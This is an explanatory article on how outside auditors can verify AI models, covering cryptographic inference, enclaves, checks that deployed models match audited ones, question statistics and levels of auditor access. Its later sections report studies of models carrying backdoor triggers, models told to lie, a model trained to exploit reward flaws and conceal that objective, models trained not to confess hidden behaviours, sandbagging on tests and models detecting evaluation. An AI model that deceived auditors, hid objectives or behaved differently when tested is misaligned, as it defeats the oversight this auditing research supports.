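Both parties know $E$ and $d$ and hold shares of $A$, $b$ and $C$, so each can compute its share of the right-hand side alone. One of them also adds the term $Ed$.

A transformer layer starts by multiplying each token's vector by three weight matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value. The two parties do this with the method above, then use it again to multiply queries by keys, which gives the attention scores. For softmax they need protocols that compare shared numbers and look up exponentials in a table without revealing which entry they used. They then use the softmax results to take a weighted sum of the values, and run the feed-forward part of the layer, which also has a non-linear step. They have to round after most multiplications. Finally, they can run the grading code on the shares too, and reveal only a score.

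Each non-linear step requires several exchanges of messages, and these steps recur in dozens of layers for every token the model writes. Communication therefore makes up much of the overhead, as *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) notes. That paper's protocol, built on a multi-party system called SIGMA, was still about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge method on one pass through Llama-2-7B. The comparison dates from February, before the faster proof systems appeared.

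The multi-party protocols with the least overhead assume that both parties follow the rules. A dishonest developer could supply the weights of a safer model, and the auditor wouldn't notice. Stronger protocols detect cheating and can check the weights against a published commitment, but they add more overhead. The February paper suggests a safeguard with less overhead. If a provider can't see what it is computing, the user can verify its work by adding a few extra tokens.

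### A hybrid with an enclave

*Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) speeds up the computation by still using an enclave for the non-linear steps. The client controls the enclave, and the weights stay on the cloud provider's ordinary GPUs. In an audit, the client would be the auditor and the provider would be the developer.

The enclave hides its data $X$ by adding a random mask $M$. The provider computes $(X+M)W=XW+MW$, and the enclave subtracts $MW$. To find $MW$ without knowing $W$, the enclave builds every mask as $M=M_{\text{pvt}}M_{\text{pub}}$, where $M_{\text{pub}}$ is a fixed matrix with fewer rows than columns. The provider sends it $M_{\text{pub}}W$ once at the start. The answers are identical to the original model's. The best attack tested recovered over 97.5% of tokens without the masks and an average of 1.34% with them.

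The published equations nevertheless have a gap. The provider knows $M_{\text{pub}}$, so it can find a non-zero matrix $N$ for which $M_{\text{pub}}N=0$. Multiplying the masked data by $N$ gives

$$(X+M)N = XN + M_{\text{pvt}}M_{\text{pub}}N = XN,$$

so part of the data reaches the provider unmasked. Adding rows to $M_{\text{pub}}$ would shrink that part, but would also tell the enclave more about $W$. The design shouldn't protect valuable questions until someone has tested it against this attack. It also assumes that the provider runs the right model.

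### Homomorphic encryption: computing on locked data

With homomorphic encryption, the auditor encrypts the questions, the developer runs the model on the encrypted data, and only the auditor can decrypt the result. In a typical scheme, the encryption of a number $m$ is a pair $(a,b)$ with

$$b = a\cdot s + \Delta m + e \pmod q.$$

Here $s$ is the auditor's secret key, $a$ is a random vector, $e$ is a small random error and $\Delta$ is a large scaling factor. Someone who knows $s$ can subtract $a\cdot s$, divide by $\Delta$ and round away the error. The pair looks random to everyone else.

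If the developer multiplies both parts by a weight $w$, the result is

$$wb = (wa)\cdot s + \Delta(wm) + we,$$

which is an encryption of $wm$ with a larger error. Adding two ciphertexts gives an encryption of the sum. The developer can therefore multiply an encrypted vector by a whole weight matrix without the key.

The rest of the layer is harder to compute. Attention scores require multiplying encrypted numbers together, which makes the error grow faster. The scheme can't calculate an exponential or a division, so the developer replaces each with a polynomial that approximates it over the expected range. Before the error makes the message unrecoverable, the developer has to run bootstrapping, a computationally intensive procedure that produces a fresh encryption of the same value with a smaller error. Some systems avoid the polynomials by switching to a multi-party protocol for the non-linear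 steps, which requires more communication.

Even the first step of a language model is difficult under homomorphic encryption, because the model looks up each token in a table of vectors that is part of the secret weights. If the auditor can't have the table, it can encrypt a list of zeros with a single 1 at the token's position, and the developer can multiply the encrypted list by the table. With Qwen's vocabulary, each token needs a list of about 150,000 entries. Huang and colleagues name the need for access to the model as one of two obstacles to using homomorphic encryption with large models, along with the amount of computation required.

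Duddu and He cite reported times of hundreds of seconds per token for cryptographic private inference, including both of these methods. Homomorphic encryption alone also gives the auditor no evidence of which model the developer ran. To provide that evidence, the developer would have to add a proof about the encrypted computation, which would require even more computation.

### What 1,000 prompts would cost

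Consider an audit of Qwen2.5-32B with 1,000 prompts of 500 tokens each, including the answers. Sable proves 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds, at a cost of 6.4 cents for the GPU. If the developer can pack the prompts together without losing speed, the whole audit takes

$$\frac{500{,}000}{4{,}096}\times 92.5\ \text{s} \approx 11{,}300\ \text{s},$$

or a little over three hours. Solberg found that proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, so the same computation without a proof takes about four minutes. For the enclave, the table uses the range of slowdowns that Asad and Grunseid measured on single GPUs, up to a 39% loss of throughput.

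Nobody appears to have measured multi-party computation on this model, so the figure for that method is a rough estimate. zkLLM takes 40 to 64 times as long as Sable for the same number of weights and tokens. If zkLLM was the method that SIGMA outperformed by a factor of 15, SIGMA would take about three to four times as long as Sable.

| Method | Time | GPU cost |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | About 4 minutes | Under \$0.20 |
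| Enclave | 4–8 minutes | Under \$0.35 |
| Proof with Sable | About 3 hours | About \$8 |
| Multi-party computation, short answers | Roughly 8–13 hours | Roughly \$40–70 for two machines, plus network traffic |

The estimate in the last row holds only if most of the tokens are in the prompts rather than the model's answers. A model can process all the tokens of a prompt in one pass, but needs a new pass for each token it generates. At 100 seconds per token, the low end of Duddu and He's range, generating 500,000 tokens would take about 19 months. Multi-party computation might therefore be feasible for a multiple-choice test, but not for one that requires essays or long tasks.

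Proofs, by contrast, are already affordable for an audit of this size, since eight dollars for the proofs is trivial next to the cost of writing 1,000 good questions. The developer would have to send the auditor about 16 gigabytes of proofs, which one CPU core could check in around 40 minutes. Proving every answer a company gives its customers would be much harder to afford, at 40 to 95 times the normal computing cost.

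### Who has to be trusted

| Method | What the developer can't see | What the auditor can't see | Whom the parties must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| API with a contract | Nothing | Weights | The developer, for both secrecy and the result |
| Enclave | Questions | Weights | The chip maker, and whoever checked the enclave's software |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Nothing | Weights | The developer not to keep the questions; for the result, only the cryptography and the checking software |
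| Multi-party computation | Questions | Weights | In cheaper versions, each other to follow the protocol, and sometimes a dealer |
| Homomorphic encryption | Questions and answers | Weights | The developer to run the right model |

No method is best on every count, so the choice depends on which party trusts the other. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) presents a system built around this idea for what it calls private benchmarking, in which the owner of a test set keeps it secret and lets others measure their models against it. If the model's owner trusts the benchmark's owner, it can hand over the model. If neither trusts the other, TRUCE offers both enclaves and cryptographic protocols. The paper reports that the overhead is negligible for enclaves and "tractable" for cryptography, but "tractable" is too optimistic for the large models and long answers of 2026. It also discusses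 how outsiders might check the quality of a benchmark that they can't read.

The parties could also combine methods by having an enclave run the model on the hidden questions and generate a zero-knowledge proof of the result before shutting down. The developer would not see the questions as long as the enclave stayed secure. If someone later broke that type of chip, they might recover the questions or the weights from a new audit, but they couldn't forge a score, because the proof doesn't depend on the chip. FlashProve's prover needs one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory and about 290 gigabytes of memory in the host computer, so a machine like the one in the Gemini test might be able to run it if it had enough host memory. Nobody appears to have tried this combination in an audit.

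## Is the model that passed the audit the model the public uses?

An audit certificate applies to one set of weights, identified by a hash or commitment. A customer who sends a prompt to the developer's API can't tell from the answer whether those weights produced it. Even if they did, the certificate is worth little if the developer knew the audit questions while building the model, or has changed the filters and instructions around it since the audit.

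Auditors mostly take the developer's word that the model they audited is the one the public uses. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance for audits. At the lowest level, which they consider the best that current audits achieve, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors check that the system they examined is the one in use only at the second level and above.

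### How the served model can differ

A company might substitute a cheaper model, or send requests elsewhere when its servers are busy. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists the likely substitutes: a smaller model from the same family, a compressed copy, a fine-tuned variant, or another company's model.

The product can also change while the weights stay the same. Developers put a system prompt (hidden instructions) before the user's text, and filters block some requests and answers. Settings such as temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token, also affect its answers.

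Some differences between the audited model and the deployed one are accidental. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug at Anthropic that for weeks kept its service from choosing the most likely tokens. Users who wrote in English sometimes got Thai or Chinese characters back. A hash of the weights would not have revealed the bug, because the bug was in the step that picks tokens.

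### Matching hashes and proving answers

If the public service runs in an enclave, its attestation report can include a hash of the weights, and the customer's software can compare it with the hash in the audit certificate. Cai and colleagues consider enclaves the most robust remedy, but this works only if developers adopt them.

The comparison covers only what the enclave measures. A developer could still change a filter that runs on an ordinary server, so the certificate and the enclave's report on the service would both need to cover the weights, inference code, settings, system prompt and filters. The customer's software also has to check that report on every connection, or the developer could send some requests to a machine outside the enclave.

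The developer could instead prove that its answers came from the committed model. Since proofs take far more computing than the answers themselves, it would probably prove only a sample. Customers could request proofs after receiving signed answers, so the developer wouldn't know in advance which answers it would have to prove. If another model had produced 1% of the answers, 300 randomly chosen requests would catch at least one with probability

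$$1-0.99^{300}\approx 95\%.$$

A proof about the model doesn't cover a filter that edits the answer afterwards. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) makes a more ambitious proposal, which is to add a second processor to each AI chip, inside a tamper-proof case. The weights would be readable only on approved devices, which would run the model only with specified safeguards in place. This remains a proposal, and its proponents expect early versions to compromise on security.

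### Re-running a sample of requests

Someone with a trusted copy of the audited model could give it the same prompts as the public model and compare the answers. Exact comparison fails because the same model can answer the same prompt differently, as rounding varies with the hardware and with how many requests it handles at once. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which one prompt, run 1,000 times with the model always choosing its most likely token, gave 80 different outputs.

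Their method, DiFR, tolerates this noise. A model gives each possible token $i$ a score $\ell_i$. Common software then adds random noise $g_i$, multiplied by the temperature $T$, and picks the token with the highest total. The noise comes from a seed, a starting number for the random number generator, so a checker who knows the seed can reproduce it. The checker feeds the prompt and the finished answer through the trusted copy in a single pass, which is faster than generating the answer again. For each served token $t$, it calculates

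$$\delta = \max_i(\ell_i + T g_i) - (\ell_t + T g_t).$$

If the trusted copy would have picked the same token, $\delta$ is zero. Rounding can change which of two nearly tied tokens is picked, which gives a small $\delta$, while a different model produces larger or more frequent nonzero values of $\delta$.

Over 98% of tokens matched exactly when the provider was honest. Averaging the gaps over 300 tokens distinguished a 4-bit compressed model from the original almost perfectly. For one model, a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 was harder to detect when the provider and the checker used different GPUs.

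The checker needs the weights, so the method suits open models best. For a proprietary model, the trusted copy could run in an enclave like the one used for the audit. The auditor would send ordinary requests to the public API, and the developer would give the enclave the seeds and any hidden instructions. This seems feasible, but it needs the developer's continuing cooperation.

### Testing through the API alone

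An auditor without that cooperation can only study the model's answers. Cai and colleagues found that most methods that do this miss small changes to the model. Earlier researchers had used text classifiers to tell different models apart with about 98% accuracy, but these classifiers scored close to 50%, no better than guessing, at telling a model from its compressed copy. Benchmarks did little better, since Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on MMLU and its compressed version scored 77.8%. Asking the model for its name is useless if a system prompt tells it to give a different one.

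Token probabilities gave a much stronger signal, but some APIs don't return them, and the auditor again needs a reference copy. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

A newer test needs only text. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a model to choose at random from a short list of numbers, letters or colours. Models have habitual favourites, so the pattern of choices over many repetitions works as a fingerprint. The auditor asks five such questions 50 times each and compares the pattern for each question with a stored fingerprint of the genuine model. Each comparison gives a p-value $p_j$, the probability of a difference at least this large if the models were the same. The test combines the five values as

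$$T=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}\tan\!\left[\pi\left(\tfrac12-p_j\right)\right], \qquad p=\frac12-\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan T.$$

A strong difference on one question is enough to make the combined value small. If four questions give 0.5 and the fifth gives 0.0001, the combined value is about 0.0005, whereas a simple average would be about 0.4.

The team tested all 240 ordered pairs of 16 current models and detected most substitutions easily. For the four models they studied most closely, over 99.5% of decisions were correct, and each test cost 0.3 to 4.8 cents.

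The test also flagged models when only their configuration had changed. GPT-6 Sol failed every time after larger configuration changes, such as being given a persona or told to prefer the last option. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports a test that was less sensitive to small adjustments. It flagged 78% of model substitutions and 8% of small temperature changes, but also 61% of cases where the same model had switched between minimum and high reasoning effort.

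Changing the system prompt changes the product, so for an auditor, an alarm about it isn't really false. But the auditor would have to ask the developer what happened.

Miao and colleagues took most of their reference fingerprints from the developers' official APIs. That makes sense for checking a reseller, but an audit needs to check the official API itself. The auditor could instead take the fingerprint from the model in the enclave during the audit, which takes 5,000 short requests, and then test the public API as often as they liked. A developer might still notice someone repeatedly asking for random numbers and send those requests to the audited model. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence that a developer determined to cheat hasn't swapped the model, though the test would catch careless substitution with little effort.

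### Fine-tuned versions

Many companies pay a developer to fine-tune a model on their own data. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the original model's audit no longer covers the result, and the customer can't see whether the developer did the training as agreed. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTUNE, a system that lets the customer check both the training and the model's later answers without receiving the weights.

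AFTUNE divides the training run into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model over a few training steps. The developer trains on ordinary GPUs, saves the values that enter and leave each block, and sends the customer hashes of those values. When training ends, the customer picks blocks at random. An enclave loads the saved values for those blocks, checks them against the hashes, repeats the calculation and compares the results. The output of one block is the input of the next, so the checks link the final model back to the customer's own data and the published hash of the base model. The enclave needs to hold only one block at a time, so it can check models too large to fit in its memory.

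With a tenth of the blocks wrong, ten random checks find at least one of them about 65% of the time. The odds for Llama-3.1-8B, with blocks of four layers and eight steps, depend heavily on the kind of cheating:

| What the developer does | Blocks checked | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skips a quarter of the training steps | 5% | 87% |
| Replaces 10% of the training examples | 20%, chosen from all blocks | 36% |
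| Replaces 10% of the training examples | 10% of the blocks that read the data | 98% |
| Alters 10% of the weights at one step | 50% | 50% |

The last row is the most worrying for safety, because a developer could plant a hidden behaviour by altering a few layers once. The customer would have to check every block to rule that out.

AFTUNE made training the two language models take 11–36% longer, and its records for 2,048 training examples filled 131 to 304 gigabytes. After training, recording the models' answers made them take 4–15% longer, and an enclave took 6 to 27 seconds to check part of one answer. At 16-bit precision, normal rounding errors in the answers were large enough to hide deliberate tampering, so Jin and colleagues recommend using at least 32-bit numbers for answers, which need twice as much memory as 16-bit numbers.

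They rejected zero-knowledge proofs as too slow. The provers released in late 2026 are fast enough to prove that a particular model produced an answer, but they are still too slow to prove full fine-tuning of large models.

### Commit first, then draw the questions

Even if the public gets exactly the model that passed, the developer may have built that model to pass those particular questions. Luck and colleagues examined nine published schemes for certifying models with cryptography and found six at least partly vulnerable to a dishonest developer. They repair the problem by fixing the order of events:

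1. The developer publishes a commitment to its model.
2. The auditor draws questions at random from an agreed population and sends them.
3. The developer proves that the committed model meets the pass mark on those questions.

A test score predicts performance on other questions only if the model is independent of the test questions. If the developer has trained the model on those questions, even a perfect score doesn't show how well it would do on others, and a zero-knowledge proof would only confirm the score. The developer can rule this out by committing to the model before seeing the questions.

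If the auditor draws questions from a public benchmark, the developer may have trained on all of it, and the result applies only to that benchmark. In an enclave audit the developer never sees the questions, but it is still sensible to choose them after the commitment, in case an earlier set has leaked.

### What 1,000 fresh questions can establish

Suppose the model fails a fraction $p$ of all questions in the population, and a fraction $\hat p$ of the $n$ questions the auditor draws. If the draws are independent, Hoeffding's inequality limits how far apart the two can be:

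$$\Pr(|\hat p-p|\ge\delta)\le 2e^{-2n\delta^2}.$$

For 95% confidence, the right-hand side must equal 0.05. With 1,000 questions this gives

$$\delta=\sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2\times 1{,}000}}\approx 0.043,$$

or 4.3 percentage points either way. A model that fails 10% of the test could have a true failure rate anywhere from 5.7% to 14.3%.

A direct calculation gives a tighter limit for rare failures. A model with failure rate $p$ passes all 1,000 questions with probability $(1-p)^{1000}$, which stays above 5% until $p$ reaches about 0.3%. A perfect score is therefore compatible with a failure rate of about 0.3%, which would mean up to 3,000 failures a day if the public sent a million similar requests daily.

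| Fresh questions | Margin at 95% confidence | Highest failure rate still plausible after no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.6 points | 3% |
| 1,000 | 4.3 points | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 1.4 points | 0.03% |

Luck and colleagues accept a model if its observed error rate is at most $t+\delta$, where $t$ is the target and $\delta$ is the margin. This rule rarely fails a model that meets the target, but it guarantees only that the true rate is below $t+2\delta$. With a 5% target and 1,000 questions, a model could pass with 9.3% observed errors, and its true rate could be as high as 13.6%. An auditor more worried about passing a dangerous model could accept only models with at most 0.7% observed errors, but would then fail many that meet the target. Asking more questions reduces both problems. With 10,000 questions and $\delta$ set at two percentage points, each kind of mistake has a probability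 below 0.1%.

All these figures hold only if the questions are independent. If an auditor writes 100 questions and rewords each one ten times, the margin could be closer to 13.6 points than to 4.3. The figures also describe only average use. Someone trying to misuse the model will search for prompts that work, so a failure rate of 0.3% is little protection. The figures also don't hold if the model behaves differently when it is being tested.

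### Why questions wear out

In the repaired protocol, the developer sees the questions in step 2. Its next model is therefore no longer independent of them, so each set of questions can certify only one model. To get around this, Luck and colleagues suggest gathering fresh questions regularly, hiding them with secure multi-party computation, or auditing continuously on users' own requests. An enclave can also hide the questions. Brundage and colleagues advise adding canary data, distinctive items that can later reveal whether a model has trained on the test.

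Hidden questions also wear out, though more slowly, because every score the developer learns carries some information about them. Suppose it submits 27 models, as many as Meta tried on Chatbot Arena, and publishes the best result. If it fixed all 27 in advance, the margin that covers every one of them is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2\times 27/0.05)}{2\times 1{,}000}}\approx 0.059,$$

or 5.9 points instead of 4.3. If it used each score to adjust the next model, the margin could be wider still. An auditor who reuses hidden questions should therefore limit the number of attempts and report how many there were.

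### When does an update need a new audit?

Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks because developers change their products so often. They recommend that each certificate list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety configuration and the way users reach the model. If one of these changes materially, the certificate would lose its full status until someone has reviewed the change. Aviation and information security have similar rules. For AI, there is no agreement on how large a change must be to count as material.

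If every changed hash triggered a full audit, correcting a comma in the system prompt would require the same audit as retraining the model, which would discourage developers from fixing security problems quickly. It would be more practical to run a short automatic test when the hash changes, and require a full audit only if the results differ or the change is of a kind agreed beforehand. Those kinds could reasonably include new training, compression, new tools and weaker filters.

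The short test would miss modest changes. If the auditor gives each version its own 1,000 fresh questions, the Hoeffding bound on the chance difference between their scores is 6.1 points. Giving both versions the same hidden questions would reveal smaller differences, because both would face the same mix of easy and hard questions. This is a good reason to keep some questions in an enclave for reuse, even though they become less reliable each time they are used.

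Developers may also make changes without announcing them, so Brundage and colleagues want continuous automatic monitoring of API behaviour. An hourly fingerprint test would cost at most about \$1.15 a day at Miao and colleagues' prices, but at the usual 5% threshold it would raise about one false alarm a day. The auditor would therefore need a stricter threshold or a second test before reopening the audit. The auditor and developer should agree on what would reopen it before the first audit, since otherwise the developer will decide which of its own changes count.

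## How much access does an auditor need?

In the Gemini test, the auditors had black-box access, meaning they sent prompts and read the answers. That is enough to support some conclusions about a model but far too little for others. Researchers have proposed standard levels of access since 2023, but few had measured how much each kind helps until 2026. Those measurements don't support a simple rule that more access is better.

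### The case against outputs alone

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) make the best-known argument for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. At the time, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of proprietary models had received only black-box access and some documentation.

An auditor can try only a tiny share of all possible inputs and has to guess which ones matter. The guesses tend to miss failures that ordinary test sets don't cover. One such failure is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a secret trigger. If the trigger is three words picked at random from a list of 10,000, there are $10^{12}$ possibilities. An auditor who tried a million of them would have a one-in-a-million chance of finding it.

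White-box access makes it easier for an auditor to find inputs that cause a model to fail. With an image classifier, the auditor can use gradients to calculate in one pass how a slight change to each pixel would affect the result, then change all the pixels in the most damaging direction. The simplest black-box method changes one value at a time, which takes about 150,000 queries per step for a small colour photograph. Text is harder to attack this way because a word can't change slightly, but researchers have found workarounds. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from a white-box search on an open model. A black-box auditor can use attacks found this way too, which slightly weakens the case for white-box access.

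A model's internals might also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model flatters its users' political views. Outputs can only provide examples where it didn't. If no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether a user had claimed to be liberal or conservative, the model would be unlikely to be adapting its answers to the user's politics. But the auditor would need to know that the classifiers could detect this information if it were present.

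Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

### What outputs can establish

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat black-box access as the necessary minimum. They emphasise that it works with any architecture, lets the auditor try new inputs, shows how the system would behave in practice and exposes fewer secrets. They leave open which audits need more access.

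If an audit's questions may have leaked into the model's training data, an auditor who sees only the model's answers to them can evaluate the model accurately only if nearly all the questions that matter come from a small set (Talwar, 2026, *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*). Otherwise, the model could have memorised the audit questions and get everything else wrong.

A few extra queries can help. Suppose a program $f$ should multiply its input by a fixed number. For any random $r$, a correct program satisfies

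$$f(x)=f(x+r)-f(r),$$

so the auditor can check a possibly memorised answer against two fresh ones. Talwar connects evaluation to this kind of self-correction, which comes from research on program testing. Most questions in a safety audit have no such exact relation to one another, so keeping the questions secret is the more practical remedy.

### Proposed levels of access

In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) divided access into five kinds: sampling answers, fine-tuning, inspecting internals, modifying internals, and information about how the developer built the model. They reviewed 66 safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers. Five of the 15 papers on evaluation relied on API access alone, compared with none of the 25 on interpretability, the study of how a model's internals produce its behaviour.

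The interviewees thought that seeing a model's answers to prompts was enough for many evaluations at the time, but might not be enough for evaluating later models. The counts also reflect what access researchers could get, since seven interviewees, all academics, said that limited access had influenced which projects they pursued.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, proposed three levels that combine access to the model with information and time. Each level includes everything in the one before:

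| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Answers, written reasoning, training checkpoints, versions without safeguards | System prompt, outline of the training data, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2, grey-box | Token probabilities, sampling controls, safety-filter responses, fine-tuning on the auditor's data | How the developer ran its own tests | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in capability |
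| AL3, white-box | Activations, gradients, fine-tuning towards any goal the auditor defines | Detailed make-up of the training data, full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | Release decisions that depend on the result |

Even AL1 gives an auditor much more access than a customer gets through the API. Charnock and colleagues consider it the minimum under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. In practice, auditors have had less than this minimum. For example, Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside auditor who had tried white-box methods on a proprietary model.

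Other schemes use similar labels for different things. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported project, adopts the names AL1 to AL3 but moves system prompts and raw written reasoning up to AL2. Brundage and colleagues allow access to the scores behind token probabilities at their lowest level of assurance, whereas Charnock and colleagues reserve probabilities for AL2. Because "black-box" or "level 1" could mean several things, an audit report should list what the auditor was able to do.

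Developers have reasons to resist even grey-box access. A language model computes its scores for all possible next tokens by multiplying a hidden vector $h$ by a fixed matrix:

$$\ell = Wh.$$

If $h$ has $d$ entries, the score vectors from any number of prompts span at most $d$ dimensions. An outsider who collects enough of these vectors can work out $d$, which helps reveal the model's size and architecture.

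### Trading access for queries and computing

These proposals mostly rest on expert judgement. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) instead measured how the auditor's level of access, number of queries and computing power affect an audit. A neural network called a probe performs each audit, and its number of adjustable parameters represents computing power.

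One way to study how much access an auditor needs is to record the best performance found, $P(\ell,n,p)$, for access level $\ell$, $n$ queries and a probe with $p$ parameters, then draw curves through combinations that perform equally well. If a curve joins high access and few queries to low access and many queries, the auditor can make up for less access with more queries, or the reverse. Drawing these curves requires full access and known correct answers, so the method can inform rules for audits but isn't itself an audit. Other auditing methods might perform better with the same resources.

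Two of the three tasks use a measure called AUROC. Take one lie and one honest reply at random, and let $s$ be the detector's score for each. Then

$$\text{AUROC}=\Pr(s_{\text{lie}}>s_{\text{honest}})+\tfrac12\Pr(s_{\text{lie}}=s_{\text{honest}}).$$

A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that every lie scores higher than every honest reply.

| | Fairness gap | False reports | Lies |
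|---|---|---|---|
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four open language models, 24 to 72 billion weights |
| Queries | 4–100 per estimate | 1–1,400 per model | 100–3,000 transcripts per model |
| Benefit of more access | Error falls by 0.01–0.03 | AUROC rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | One hidden layer adds 0.13, each further layer 0.01 or less |
| Benefit of more queries | Error falls by 0.04–0.10 with larger probes | Little after about 100 | 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them |
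| Benefit of a larger probe | Error falls by 0.02–0.10 | Little beyond the smallest sizes | At most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts |

The fairness gap is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups, $A=0$ and $A=1$:

$$\Delta=\big|\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid A=1]-\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid A=0]\big|.$$

This definition depends only on the model's outputs, so it makes sense that access to its internals adds little. An auditor can estimate the gap by averaging the outputs for each group, which takes almost no computation. The benefit of larger probes may therefore not apply to other methods.

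In the second task, a dishonest developer receives the auditor's input but reports the model's response to a similar input that gets the opposite prediction with about the same confidence. The probe did no better than chance when it saw only the prediction, however many queries it had, because a yes or no doesn't show which input produced it. Access to the underlying score raised AUROC by 0.08, the last hidden layer by another 0.06 and the first hidden layer by 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing.

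Auditors can also guard against false reports without access to internals. An enclave or a zero-knowledge proof can show that the agreed model computed the answer from the auditor's own input, which is much stronger evidence than an AUROC of 0.69.

### Detecting lies

For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used a public collection of transcripts in which language models judge whether statements are true. Some system prompts included an instruction to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had received that instruction and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly. The probe received the question and the reply but not the system prompt.

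With 3,000 transcripts and no access to hidden layers, AUROC averaged 0.90. With access to one hidden layer, it averaged 0.92 for 100 transcripts and 0.98 for 3,000. Goyal and colleagues conclude that, on average, more data doesn't fully replace access. Still, having thirty times as many transcripts nearly made up for the missing layer.

The trade-off between access and data also varied by model. With the reply text alone, AUROC was 0.91 for Gemma but 0.78 for Mistral. For Mistral, more data could make up for the missing layers. A rule based on one model could therefore require too much or too little access to another.

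The useful access was also quite narrow. For each reply, the probe received an average of the layer's activations, compressed to 256 numbers. A developer might agree to release those numbers, or to run the probe and release only the result, without giving the auditor unrestricted access to the model's internals.

With full access and the most training data, the probes' AUROC averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on but only 0.67 on new kinds. When models gave a different answer because the user had stated a harmful purpose, AUROC fell to about chance, at 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral. In this case, probes that used hidden layers as well as token probabilities did worse than probes that used token probabilities alone. Beyond about 560 transcripts, more training data also tended to reduce performance on new kinds of lies. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had partly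 learned to recognise the instruction to lie, which is absent when a model lies for another reason.

In practice, an auditor would need labelled lies of the right kind from the model under audit, which it doesn't have. Even a good lie detector raises many false alarms when lies are rare. With an AUROC of 0.98, a detector might catch 90% of lies while flagging 5% of honest replies. If 100 of 10,000 replies were lies, it would flag 90 lies and 495 honest replies.

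### Looking for hidden objectives

An auditor may not know what it is looking for. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers earned rewards and to conceal this objective. They challenged four teams to discover it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three succeeded. Those three had the weights and training data, while the fourth had only API access. Goyal and colleagues also cite this contrast.

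The game, often read as support for white-box access, can't show whether the weights or the training data made the difference, because the successful teams had both. A single team's failure is also weak evidence that the task was impossible through an API.

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent so they could repeat the exercise many times. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour each time.

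With ordinary chat, the agent identified 35.5% of the behaviours. The best three tools, all black-box, raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. They make the model start its reply with chosen words, write the user's next message, or continue plain text outside the chat format. A second AI model supplied many varied prompts for each tool, and without that help the same techniques were no better than ordinary chat. Many commercial APIs don't offer these controls, so an auditor who wanted them would still have to negotiate for more access than a customer gets.

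White-box tools did worse than these three. One white-box tool, which shifted the model's activations towards honesty, reduced success to 22.3%, partly because the model admitted to faults it didn't have and the agent then investigated them. White-box tools did help on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had the milder training against confession, raising average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the hardest group of models, no tool of either kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

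The case for black-box audits is still unsettled. Sheshadri and colleagues mention another 2025 game in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. For backdoors and secret loyalties, *AI Integrity* (2026) recommends combining white-box tests with audits of the training data. It relies partly on Casper and colleagues for its view that black-box tests are inadequate, so it adds little independent evidence.

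Internals may also show whether a model can tell a test from ordinary use, which would affect how far an auditor could trust its answers. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) compared probes of the models' internals with the models' own answers in 11 open models and found that the probes generally did better. For one model with a billion weights, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.873, while the model's own answers were right 50.8% of the time. These two measures aren't directly comparable, and a probe may detect stylistic differences between the test prompts and the ordinary ones that have no effect on the model's behaviour.

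### From staged models to frontier models

Some of these findings follow from the kind of claim being tested, so they should hold for a model of any size. A fairness gap is always a property of a model's outputs, and a random trigger is as hard to guess in a frontier model as in a small one.

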